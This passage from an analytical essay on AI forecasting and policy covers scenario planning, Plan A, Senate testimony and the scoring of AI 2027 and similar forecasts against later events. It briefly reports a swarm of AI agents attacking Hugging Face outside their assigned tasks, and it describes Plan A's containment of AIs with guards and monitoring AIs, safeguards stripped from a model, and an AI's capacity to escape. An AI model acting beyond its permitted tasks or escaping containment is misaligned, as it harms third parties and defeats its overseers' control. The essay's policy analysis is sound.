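|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| AI is fairly safe | 20% | 4% | 2% |

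The law halves the risk in both cases. Yet the chance of an accident is 16.4% if the law passes and 11.2% if it doesn't, because the law's passage is a sign that AI is dangerous. A forecaster could report both figures correctly, and a senator could still wrongly conclude that the law causes accidents.

In November 2026 Alexander discussed whether AI forecasters could handle conditional questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully grasp what a conditional question was. The experts Alexander talked to thought AIs were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, and expected gradual improvement. The institute is preparing a better test.

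AIs might eventually be better than people at answering questions about causes. In the example above, a forecaster who considers dangerous and safe AI separately will see that the law helps. Ten such yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to consider separately but not for an AI. At least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method can only correct for factors that someone has thought to include.

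Nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened without a law, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure its effect. Alexander grants that the real world is harder to forecast than the game, but thinks the gap between ordinary and causal questions may be similar in both. That may be optimistic for AI policy, because Freeciv has fixed rules and nobody knows how an intelligence explosion would work. AI forecasters, like human ones, also tend to underestimate AI. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

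### Triggers

A trigger is an observable event, named in advance, that starts a planned action or a review. Without triggers, a government can treat each new development as not quite serious enough and never act. For example, Sarma and colleagues say that planners who had assumed long timelines should revise their assumptions if AI systems can complete several-week software projects without help, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

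Both examples need tighter definitions before anyone could use them. The second trigger was already close by METR's January 2026 estimate of up to a half, but far away if only research done without human involvement counts. Similarly, AI reaches multiweek projects sooner on easily checked software than on messier work. A government would have to choose the test and the organisation that runs it beforehand, or people will argue about whether the trigger has occurred instead of responding to it.

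A trigger also has to come early enough. Suppose it takes 18 months to develop a way to verify a treaty, and superintelligence arrives 12 months after AI research is automated. A government that waits for that automation before starting development will be six months late. It would need an earlier trigger for funding verification and could keep the automation of AI research as the trigger for signing the treaty.

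Different policies need different evidence. Sarma and colleagues would base safety rules on what AI can do and whether it changes an existing danger, for example by shifting the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. They think help for workers can follow observed job losses, and that investment in innovation should continue whatever anyone believes about timelines. Waiting to observe job losses is sensible if they are gradual, but if they come all at once, governments will have little time to help.

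Their remaining recommendations mostly aim to improve the evidence. They want benchmarks that companies can't train on and monitoring more often than once a year. They want AI companies to use a standard method to track how much of their own research AI does, and they want forecasters from more disciplines, including economics and history. Most relevant here, they want independent organisations to challenge the assumptions of influential models, vary the inputs and compare predictions with events. The errors that titotal found in the AI Futures Project's first timelines model show why influential models need this independent testing.

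### One scenario or several

A policymaker also needs to know how confident the modeller is in each assumption, to avoid relying entirely on someone's best guess. One detailed scenario is a good way to find contradictions in a plan, but a plan can work in that scenario and fail in most others. Testing it against several scenarios shows how robust it is.

The Centre for Future Generations built its five scenarios for this purpose, with feedback from an independent group of experts. They differ in whether AI research accelerates itself and whether one actor or many control advanced AI, and each has two endings. In the "Plateau" scenario, a leading company bets on one last enormous training run. If the run disappoints, AI stocks crash, but cheap open models, which anyone can download and adapt, keep improving everyday life. If it succeeds, another company publishes a similar model, hackers remove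 its safeguards in December 2027, and a wave of automated attacks follows. Governments ban publishing such models only after copies have spread everywhere.

Governments have published similar sets of scenarios. In 2023 the British Government Office for Science released five scenarios for 2030, none of them a prediction. They differ in how capable and safe AI is, who controls it, how widely people use it, and how countries relate to each other, and in one of them AI falls short of expectations.

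Comparing some measures across the two Plateau endings and *AI 2027* shows what a set of scenarios adds:

| Measure | Plateau, training run fails | Plateau, training run succeeds | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better cyber defences | Useful, since cybercrime rises anyway | Very useful | Some use, but the main danger is inside the company |
| Early ban on publishing powerful open models | Harmful, since open models keep prices low | Very useful | Little effect |
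| Treaty to slow AI research | Mostly wasted | Might prevent the training run | Possibly decisive |

Better cyber defences help in every future, so a government can start on them now. The value of the other two measures depends on which future is coming, so the government might prepare them and decide in advance what would trigger their use. It should also consider how likely each future is and how bad it could be, not just how many futures a measure helps in. The treaty is decisive in only one future, but if that future ends in extinction, even a fairly small chance of it could outweigh the rest.

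### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity well enough to guide policy. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers crash, but no past events resemble extinction by AI closely enough to do the same. There is also no theory of AI and society comparable to the physics astronomers use to work out an asteroid's path. That leaves personal judgement, and they argue that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster can judge very rare events.

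For example, suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.1% chance and another gives each a 1% chance. If none of the disasters happens, that is evidence for the first forecaster's estimates by only about 2.5 to 1, although the two sets of estimates differ tenfold.

They also make a political argument, which doesn't depend on statistics. They say a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In *AI as Normal Technology* they therefore recommend resilience, meaning that society becomes better at withstanding and recovering from harm, whatever its source. They favour measures such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger cyber defences, and oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few systems. The RAND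 paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also argues for resilience, as a core part of how a country competes in AI.

One reply is that governments often don't need a precise estimate. The $1 billion safety rule discussed earlier pays for itself if the probability is at least 0.2%, so governments don't need to know whether it is 2% or 20%. They do need to know for a measure that pays for itself only at 10% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against the most expensive proposals, which are the ones they most want to stop.

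Building resilience also requires a rough estimate of which disasters are likely, because a government with $10 billion to spend has to divide it between air filters, vaccine factories and spare parts for the power grid. Recovery also takes time. A society can learn from a cyberattack and repair the damage, but it couldn't do that after losing control of a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that nobody is about to build one. They may be right, but the case for relying on resilience alone then depends on a forecast.

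*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the cost of disasters that haven't happened. One group imagines catastrophes in detail, and insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how often each would occur and how much damage it would do. Officials then combine the results. The paper sorts disasters into three categories: those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Repeating the process moves disasters from the third category into the second, so that planners don't assume the worst event on record is the worst possible.

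Their precedent is American terrorism insurance. In 2024 the government asked insurers to estimate their likely losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind.

In the simplest version of their model, total losses over a period are

$$X(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where N(t) is the number of disasters by time t and each Z is the damage from one of them. If underwriters expect an AI-assisted attack once in 500 years, with average damage of $50 billion, the average loss is $100 million a year. A government can compare that with the cost of preventing the attack.

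The proposal is more convincing as a way to estimate damage and find cheap precautions than as a way to estimate probabilities such as "once in 500 years". In the Atlanta exercise, insurers were asked what the bomb would cost, which they can estimate from property values and wages, but not how likely it was. For AI, underwriters would have to guess a probability that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can know. The paper recommends keeping underwriters independent of the people who write the stories, but it also recommends detailed narratives, which could inflate the underwriters' estimates as detailed scenarios did for Tetlock's experts.

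### AI 2040: Plan A

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. This is the plan that the project's scrutiny essay had promised, a scenario with more than a dozen supplements. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

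*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how the delay works. After several alarming AI releases, the American president proposes joint regulation to China. The two countries don't trust each other, so they take control of the supply of new chips, track down about 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They then let AI improve at an agreed rate until the mid-2030s, when they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts. Guards, restricted networks and other AIs keep these systems contained while they work on alignment. Around 2040, once everyone is confident that AIs are aligned, people give them final control over things like nuclear weapons but continue to make ordinary policy themselves.

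Going too slowly is also risky. China might hide the remaining 1.5% of its chips and use them to train a dangerous military AI, though by the plan's calculations this would take over a decade. Treaties also tend to collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran, for example, lasted barely two years. Better hardware will eventually let small groups train dangerous AI. The plan therefore aims for a delay of about a decade rather than fifty years.

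Plan A meets several of the requirements well. It has a mechanism and a clear order of events, and it sets out the alternatives at the main decision point, including fighting China's AI effort, racing ahead and shutting everything down. Its foreign governments follow their incentives and cheat when they can, but it deliberately has the American government make only good decisions. That is fair in a recommendation, but it leaves the plan untested against bad decisions by the American government, the hardest actor. A reader of the launch post asked why a frightened government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies, which would be legal and probably popular. Plan A needs an answer because it relies on private companies in the 2030s.

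China's incentives are also in dispute. Alexander argues that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is behind. But under the plan, the United States would still have 35% of the world's computing power in 2040, and China would have 20%. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of the responses, includes a critic who thinks China might accept equality but would never accept a deal that makes American superiority permanent. Mowshowitz concedes that if this is right, there may be no deal both sides would sign, though a crisis could change that.

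Davidson, who built the takeoff model discussed earlier, makes the most detailed objection in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). The plan pauses software improvements around 2030 but lets computing power keep growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. A commenter replied that some experiments take a week however many chips a company has, so a day is probably too short. Even so, a faster explosion would leave less time to react than if there had never been a deal.

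Under Plan A, the United States and China each threaten to destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. Davidson doubts that either country would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence discourages each side from attacking first, whereas this plan requires a country to do so, knowing that its own data centres may be destroyed in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying whole industries would be far greater. Davidson's alternative is to stop the growth in computing power and let software improve slowly. That leaves less fuel for a sudden intelligence explosion, but software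 is easier to steal and this approach may produce AIs whose reasoning people can't read. He leans towards starting this way, though he isn't sure it is safer, and he still supports the basic idea of Plan A.

According to Mowshowitz, Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped improve the plan, complains that readers can't tell which parts the authors want and which they included for realism. Ngo would prefer a slower handover to AI and would have removed the dates, because he thinks many people will remember only that the authors want to hand over power in 2040. Larsen answers that a supplement separates the realistic parts from the hopeful ones. The supplement helps careful readers, but many more people will see the title.

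A reader of Alexander's blog wanted more about what happens if AI stops improving itself or slows down. The plan would then have imposed its economic cost for very little added safety. Mowshowitz quotes a suggestion for dealing with this from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. People who disagree about AI could agree now on a set of triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or a super-pandemic, and consider slowing AI development much more seriously if enough of them occur. Sceptics would accept because they expect none of the triggers to occur, and worriers because they expect several. In the meantime, Buterin would work on secure software, pandemic defences and other things worth having in either case.

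Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make the agreement and who would keep to it, since people have rushed past many earlier red lines. Buterin's examples also come late, so a government that waits for 25% unemployment or a super-pandemic may have lost the chance to slow down safely. Earlier signs, such as the share of AI research that is automated, would leave more time, but sceptics would be less willing to accept them because they might actually occur.

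Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls this the opposite of the truth. In a reply to another critique, *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal*, one of the authors describes the plan as fairly unstructured, with public research, the threat against data centres, and countries otherwise working things out case by case. Both sides have a point, because the daily regulation is flexible but a country that has moved its data centres to Mongolia can't easily reverse that decision.

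Despite these problems, Plan A is much easier to criticise than its rivals, which is part of the purpose of writing it as a scenario. Larsen (2026) notes in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that nobody has publicly worked through another proposal in nearly as much depth, and asks for many competing scenarios. Until those exist, readers can't tell whether Plan A has more weak points than other proposals would or whether its weak points are just easier to see.

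### What Kokotajlo asked the Senate to do

On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. In his spoken statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he asked for much less than Plan A. He guessed there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028, and warned that their staff would then depend on AI-written explanations to know what was going on.

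He first asked for far more transparency. A group of about a thousand AI agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they knew this was outside their assigned tasks. METR could investigate only one of several such incidents and had six days on site. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more transparency.

The second request was to move computing power away from automating AI research and towards products, safety research and lower prices. Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for research and development, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share. He added that progress towards automated research at both companies should visibly slow down as a result, which anyone could check.

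The statement didn't include a forecast of how much this would help, but the AI Futures Project's own numbers allow a rough one. If a tenfold change in computing power changes the speed of research about fivefold, cutting the research share from 50% to 10% would make research about three times slower. But Plan A assumes that total computing power grows fivefold each year in the early 2030s, so after one year a company limited to 10% would have as much research computing as it had before the cut. The limit would therefore delay the company by about a year, or longer if computing power grows more slowly.

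A year could be enough to develop ways of verifying a treaty, if Congress funded them at the same time. The limit would also give companies a reason to relabel research as safety work or product development. The government could catch them only if it could see what their chips were doing, so the second request depends on the first. The limit would also slow only American companies, whose lead over China would shrink unless China did the same. Plan A was meant to solve that problem with a treaty.

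## How scenarios are scored against later events

Kokotajlo told the Senate that companies have about a 50% chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028, which nobody can check yet. But most of the 2025 and 2026 dates in *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, have passed, and several people have compared its predictions with what happened. Those comparisons are evidence about 2028 only to the extent that a good model of AI development and a bad one would have led to different predictions for 2025 and 2026.

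A prediction can help test a world model only if someone fixes a resolution rule in advance, stating what counts as the event, by what date and according to which source. A rival model must also give the event a different probability. In the prediction "The leading AI company will have revenue of $50 billion in 2026", revenue could mean the year's total sales or the annualised rate, which is the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. If a company's annualised revenue grows exponentially from $10 billion to $80 billion over the year, its total sales are only about $34 billion, so the prediction is right about the annualised rate and wrong about total sales. Almost everyone in April 2025 expected better coding models by the end of the year, so nobody deserves much credit for predicting them.

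Resolution rules also limit what people can test. *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025) is a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. Its creator left out questions that outsiders couldn't settle, such as whether OpenAI has a secret model speeding up its research. This omission is serious because the plot of *AI 2027* depends on what happens inside one company. The creator also had to clarify that "late 2026" means the end of the year.

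### Brier scores and likelihood ratios

The usual way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. If they believe the chance is *q* but report *p*, they expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

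A likelihood ratio compares two models. It is the probability that one model gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other gave. Suppose model A gives an event a 60% chance and model B gives it 20%:

| | Brier score of A | Brier score of B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.16 | 0.64 | 3 to 1 for A |
| It doesn't happen | 0.36 | 0.04 | 2 to 1 for B |

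Suppose model A gives an event a 60% chance and model B gives it 20%. If the event happens, the result favours A by 3 to 1, so someone who had trusted both models equally should put 75% on A. If it doesn't happen, they should put 33% on A. The ratios multiply when events are independent, so three such successes would favour A by 27 to 1. If both models had given the event a 90% chance, the ratio would be 1, and the result would be no help in judging which model is better.

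A single story without probabilities fits neither method. A grader who treats every sentence as a 100% forecast will give each wrong detail the worst possible score, even if the authors only thought it more likely than the alternatives. An author who writes 100 details, gives each a 30% chance and gets 70 wrong is perfectly calibrated, but this grader would score them badly. Nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio either, because the story doesn't say how probable its details were.

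Counting hits is a poor way to score forecasts. The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own yearly forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which is a success rate of 48% if partial hits count for nothing and 57% if they count for half. Neither rate can be judged good or bad without knowing how hard the forecasts were.

Authors could avoid most of this trouble by attaching rough probabilities. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers five subjects, including video games and mathematics. For each, it names an easier task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If the probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, which would give a Brier score of around 0.16.

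### The pace of progress

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, grades the *AI 2027* scenario by speed. The method is to write a detailed trajectory, wait, and check whether events are roughly following it or heading somewhere else. If events are following it, the forecasters estimate how fast the world is moving relative to the scenario, then stretch or compress the rest of the forecast to match. This relative speed is called the pace of progress, and a pace of 1 means events are on schedule.

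OpenAI was worth $300 billion when Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario on 3 April 2025. The scenario had a company reaching $500 billion in June, about two months after publication, but OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication. The pace for the valuation entry is therefore 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33.

Even this entry depends on an unstated choice of days, because the scenario gave only a month. Counting from 3 April, there are 59 days to 1 June and 211 days to 31 October, and dividing the first by the second gives a pace of 0.28. Using 30 June and 1 October instead gives 88 and 181 days, for a pace of 0.49. Lifland has given the project's own figure as 44%.

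If the world hasn't reached a milestone yet, a grader can compare actual progress with predicted progress. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI can fix real faults in software. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. The score rose 2.5 points instead of 13, or about 0.19 times the predicted pace if every point counts equally.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened by the end of 2025 |
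|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18bn | about $20bn |
| $500bn valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | The old model's central path | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Time horizon at 80% success | The graph the authors published | 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Computing power | Steady growth | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
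| AI research speed-up | Rising through 2025 | Far behind |

The time horizon has two entries because titotal found that the published graph was mistaken. AI progress was slightly ahead of the model's actual path but a third too slow compared with the graph that readers saw. The published graph seems to me the fairer standard, since a forecast nobody had seen wasn't much of a public commitment. But the model's actual path is more useful for judging whether the reasoning behind the forecast works.

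Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's takeoff lasts from the start to the end of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

This calculation assumes that the scenario has the course of events right and only the speed is in doubt. If AI research is going to stall at a certain level of automation, dividing by 0.65 gives a later date for something that will never happen. The third step is supposed to catch this, but the authors judge whether events are "roughly on track", and the method has no threshold at which they would have to conclude that events had taken a different course.

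### Which average to use

The 65% also depends on how the authors combined their results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors instead averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the type of average.

Suppose, for example, that seven predictions about computing power each have a pace of 1, and eight others, two in each of four other categories, each have a pace of 0.5. Averaging all 15 predictions gives an overall pace of 11 ÷ 15, or 73%. Averaging within each category first, and then across the five categories, gives 3 ÷ 5, or 60%.

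The authors had a decent reason for their choice. They consider computing power easier to predict than what AI will be able to do with it, so they didn't want predictions about computing power to dominate the total. They also chose the less flattering figure. Still, it would have been better to publish the rule with the scenario in April 2025, because readers would then have known that the choice came before the results.

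Critics of the 65% figure focus on the research speed-up, whose pace in the February grading was only 17%. The scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development, so readers might reasonably care more about this number than about a company's valuation. The AI Futures Project replies that the score is low largely because the team assumed too high a speed-up for early 2025. When the team wrote *AI 2027*, METR hadn't yet published its experiment in which software developers worked more slowly with AI tools. The team now thinks AI reached roughly the assumed level only at the end of 2025.

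Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario had the speed-up rising from 1.2 to 1.4 over a year, and it actually rose from 1.0 to 1.2. It grew by the predicted amount, but a grader who starts from 1.2 will record no progress. The warning against reading the 17% as a growth rate is right, but the figure still reflects a mistake about how useful AI was at the time of writing, when evidence should have been easiest to get.

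### The regradings of August and November 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Kokotajlo used about 75%, which would mean the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

The rise reflects changes in what the team graded as well as faster progress. The team dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, and graded research speed-up separately for public and internal models. Removing SWE-bench, one of the worst results, would raise the average even without further AI progress, while removing computing power would probably lower it. Readers would need the August total for the old list of predictions to know how much AI progress had sped up.

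Revenue was clearly ahead of the scenario. Todd compares the $38 billion a year that the scenario predicted for its largest company in September 2026 with about $65 billion at Anthropic, which was already more than the $55 billion predicted for the end of the year. The authors' February grading had used OpenAI's revenue. "The leading company" can be a different firm at each grading, so the prediction is somewhat easier to meet than one about a named firm.

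The biggest numerical miss was public attention to AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) measured it with an opinion survey that showed no rise, but suggested that the survey might be the wrong one, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. A reader of the forum copy disagreed, arguing that most people either had never heard of the attack on Hugging Face or dismissed it as hype. The reader trusted the survey more than the impressions of people who work on AI, who mostly meet others who care about it. One reply argued that public attention doesn't make AI develop faster or slower, so it probably shouldn't count in an estimate of timelines.

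The scenario's section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was also largely wrong. It describes the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing the acquisition of computing power. The authors saw no sign of this, though they aren't experts on China. They did better in predicting that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones. The measured gap was four months in one version of the August update and seven in another, and in both the authors called the prediction basically right. That judgment would be easier to accept if they had fixed a tolerance in advance, such as two months either way.

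*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) estimated how much AI was accelerating AI progress, which is closer to the scenario's central claim. It started from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. That put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All the authors now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given this an even chance before 2029. The update explains why he favoured 2027 in his debate with Erdil.

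The scenario's speed-up of 1.9 for the end of 2026 applied only to software research, so it isn't directly comparable with 1.7. If software accounts for half of AI progress, as in the project's first timelines model, 1.9 in software means an overall pace of 1.45, which is below 1.7. But METR's estimate is very uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration from 1.3 to 3, which, with the same 80% share, gives an AI-driven speed-up of between 1.2 and 2.4. At the lower end, the world would be behind the scenario.

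Less than two weeks later, Naam (2026) came close to the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. OpenAI and Google had published data on the length of the tasks that AI completes in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths in *AI 2027* were 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. OpenAI's figure had also grown much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied.

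Most of the gap in these ratios comes from the difference between METR's tidy tasks and real research. Naam's estimates of how the same models would do on METR's tasks were already 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The remaining factor is about 3, or roughly six months of progress if horizons double every four months, so *AI 2027* was moderately too fast as a forecast of METR's measurements. Naam's stronger point is that those measurements may be a much weaker guide to automating research than *AI 2027* assumed. If so, a company could meet the scenario's benchmark on time and still need its researchers.

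### What outsiders found

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an assessment from autumn 2025, put progress only about one month behind the scenario and considered its predictions for mid-2025 largely correct. But those predictions were made in April, at most a few months ahead. Forecasting so short a period is much easier than forecasting 2027, and many people who rejected the rest of the scenario could have done about as well.

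In April 2026 an independent tracker followed 53 of the scenario's predictions. AI agents gathered the evidence and drafted the updates, and a person approved every change of status:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three groups make up 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%. The share rises to 61% if predictions that can't be tested yet are left out, and to 87% if the "emerging" ones are left out too. A supporter and a critic could therefore cite different figures from this table, both accurately.

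The tracker's creator noticed that predictions about safety and security were coming true sooner than those about capability. The difference may be partly real, since AI became good at hacking very quickly. But the capability predictions tended to include numbers, and it's easier for a grader to decide that a loosely worded warning has come true than that a result of 74.5% meets a prediction of 85%.

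FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) is less independent, because its forecasters had contributed to the scenario's timelines supplement, though they had expected a later date than the scenario's main authors. They thought many of the details were uncomfortably close to what had happened. In the scenario, the Pentagon contracts with the leading AI company in early 2026, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In the scenario's May 2027, a company sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. In February 2026 the American government instead tried to blacklist Anthropic after the company refused to drop some limits on military use of its AI, but a judge blocked the attempt.

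The second comparison is an imperfect match, because a government quarrelling with a company is different from a company removing its own staff. A reader who wasn't already thinking of the scenario might not connect them. FutureSearch concedes that it is hard to grade a story for accuracy. The military contract did happen, but someone who expects AI to be a normal technology would have predicted it too, so the likelihood ratio between the two views is close to 1.

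Whether a prediction is judged early or late can depend on which sentence of the scenario a grader picks. Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, found thousands of serious security flaws, an ability that emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. FutureSearch matched this with a line about Agent-1, the fictional company's model in late 2025, which becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. On that reading, the prediction came true a few months late. The tracker matched Mythos with Agent-2 in early 2027 and judged the development about a year early. FutureSearch also compared Mythos with Agent-2, but judged that Mythos couldn't yet escape and survive on its own.

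The FutureSearch forecaster then moved the forecast date for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031. That change is fairly small for someone who found the parallels frightening, but it seems about right. Most of the parallels concerned politics and security, whereas the forecaster expected a later date mainly because of slow research and commercial distractions.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo wrote a longer-range scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It went through the next five years one at a time, much as *AI 2027* later did. Collier (2026) interviewed him about the results in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called the predictions "frighteningly accurate".

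The essay predicted that chatbot revenue would cover training costs in 2023. It also predicted that the United States and China would fight over chips, but in 2024 instead of 2022, when it happened. By 2025, according to the essay, developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer in "bureaucracies" (now called agent frameworks), in which several copies of a model divide up a task and check each other's work. It predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant.

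The essay's worst error was predicting that political groups would use AI so heavily for persuasion and censorship that the internet would split into separate worlds, which mostly didn't happen. Kokotajlo also expected new factories to end the chip shortage in 2024. He thought companies would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research. On some points he was too cautious. He predicted that chatbots would have hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions.

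An earlier audit, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), covers the essay's first three years. One person graded 35 predictions in about an hour, mostly from memory and intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Lifland.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
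| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The audit also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). These ratings are a rough substitute for the rival's probability in a likelihood ratio. All of Kokotajlo's plainly wrong predictions had a difficulty of at least 3.

Graders disagreed about some predictions. The audit lists the prediction that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024 among the most impressive successes, but Collier counts it as a miss because some companies did. The audit also lists the prediction that hype would begin to fade in 2024 among the worst errors, while a commenter thought it was exactly right.

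The audit then tried OpenAI's o3-mini as a grader. It found 23 valid predictions, compared with the human grader's 33, and its correctness scores differed from the human's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. It had no web access, and it confidently graded a prediction about 2030. Models have improved a lot since, but they can still follow a previous grader too closely. In March 2026, a reader posted GPT-5.4 Pro's estimate that the world was moving at 70% of the pace of *AI 2027*. The estimate was hardly independent, because the model presented it as a small revision of the authors' own 65%.

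Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should persuade people of *AI 2027*. He answered "not zero, but not infinite either". He thinks *AI 2027* should be harder to get right than the 2021 essay because, although it looks fewer years ahead, it goes through more changes in the technology, including new kinds of AI and an intelligence explosion. He also said he had been somewhat lucky with the exact dates.

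Another reason for caution is that people reread the 2021 essay partly because it did well. If 200 people had written such essays and each had a 1% chance of doing this well by luck, about two would have succeeded, and those two essays would now get the attention. Kokotajlo's success was probably more than luck, since he explained his reasoning and got several connected steps in the right order. But one essay by one person isn't enough to establish how accurate his next one will be.

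### The audits of "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. It called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and extrapolated growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Each would grow by half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of about 3.2), and together they would multiply effective computing power by ten every year.

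At least three people have audited it. The first audit, in June 2025, checked the figures against public data and found the overall pace roughly right, although the largest cluster of chips was well behind schedule. In the second, in March 2026, a person supplied the questions, Claude did the substantive analysis and Gemini criticised it. The third, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), also used Claude to gather evidence and help with the drafting, but its author reviewed the sources and accepted responsibility for the grades. Because the second and third audits both relied on Claude, they may share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

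The scorecard listed three predictions as on track, one as wrong and two as open, and left two to be graded later. The three on track were about computing power, investment and models outperforming college graduates at knowledge work. The prediction of AGI by 2027 was still open. The prediction listed as wrong was that openly published models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret algorithms. By mid-2026, the best open Chinese models were three to six months behind.

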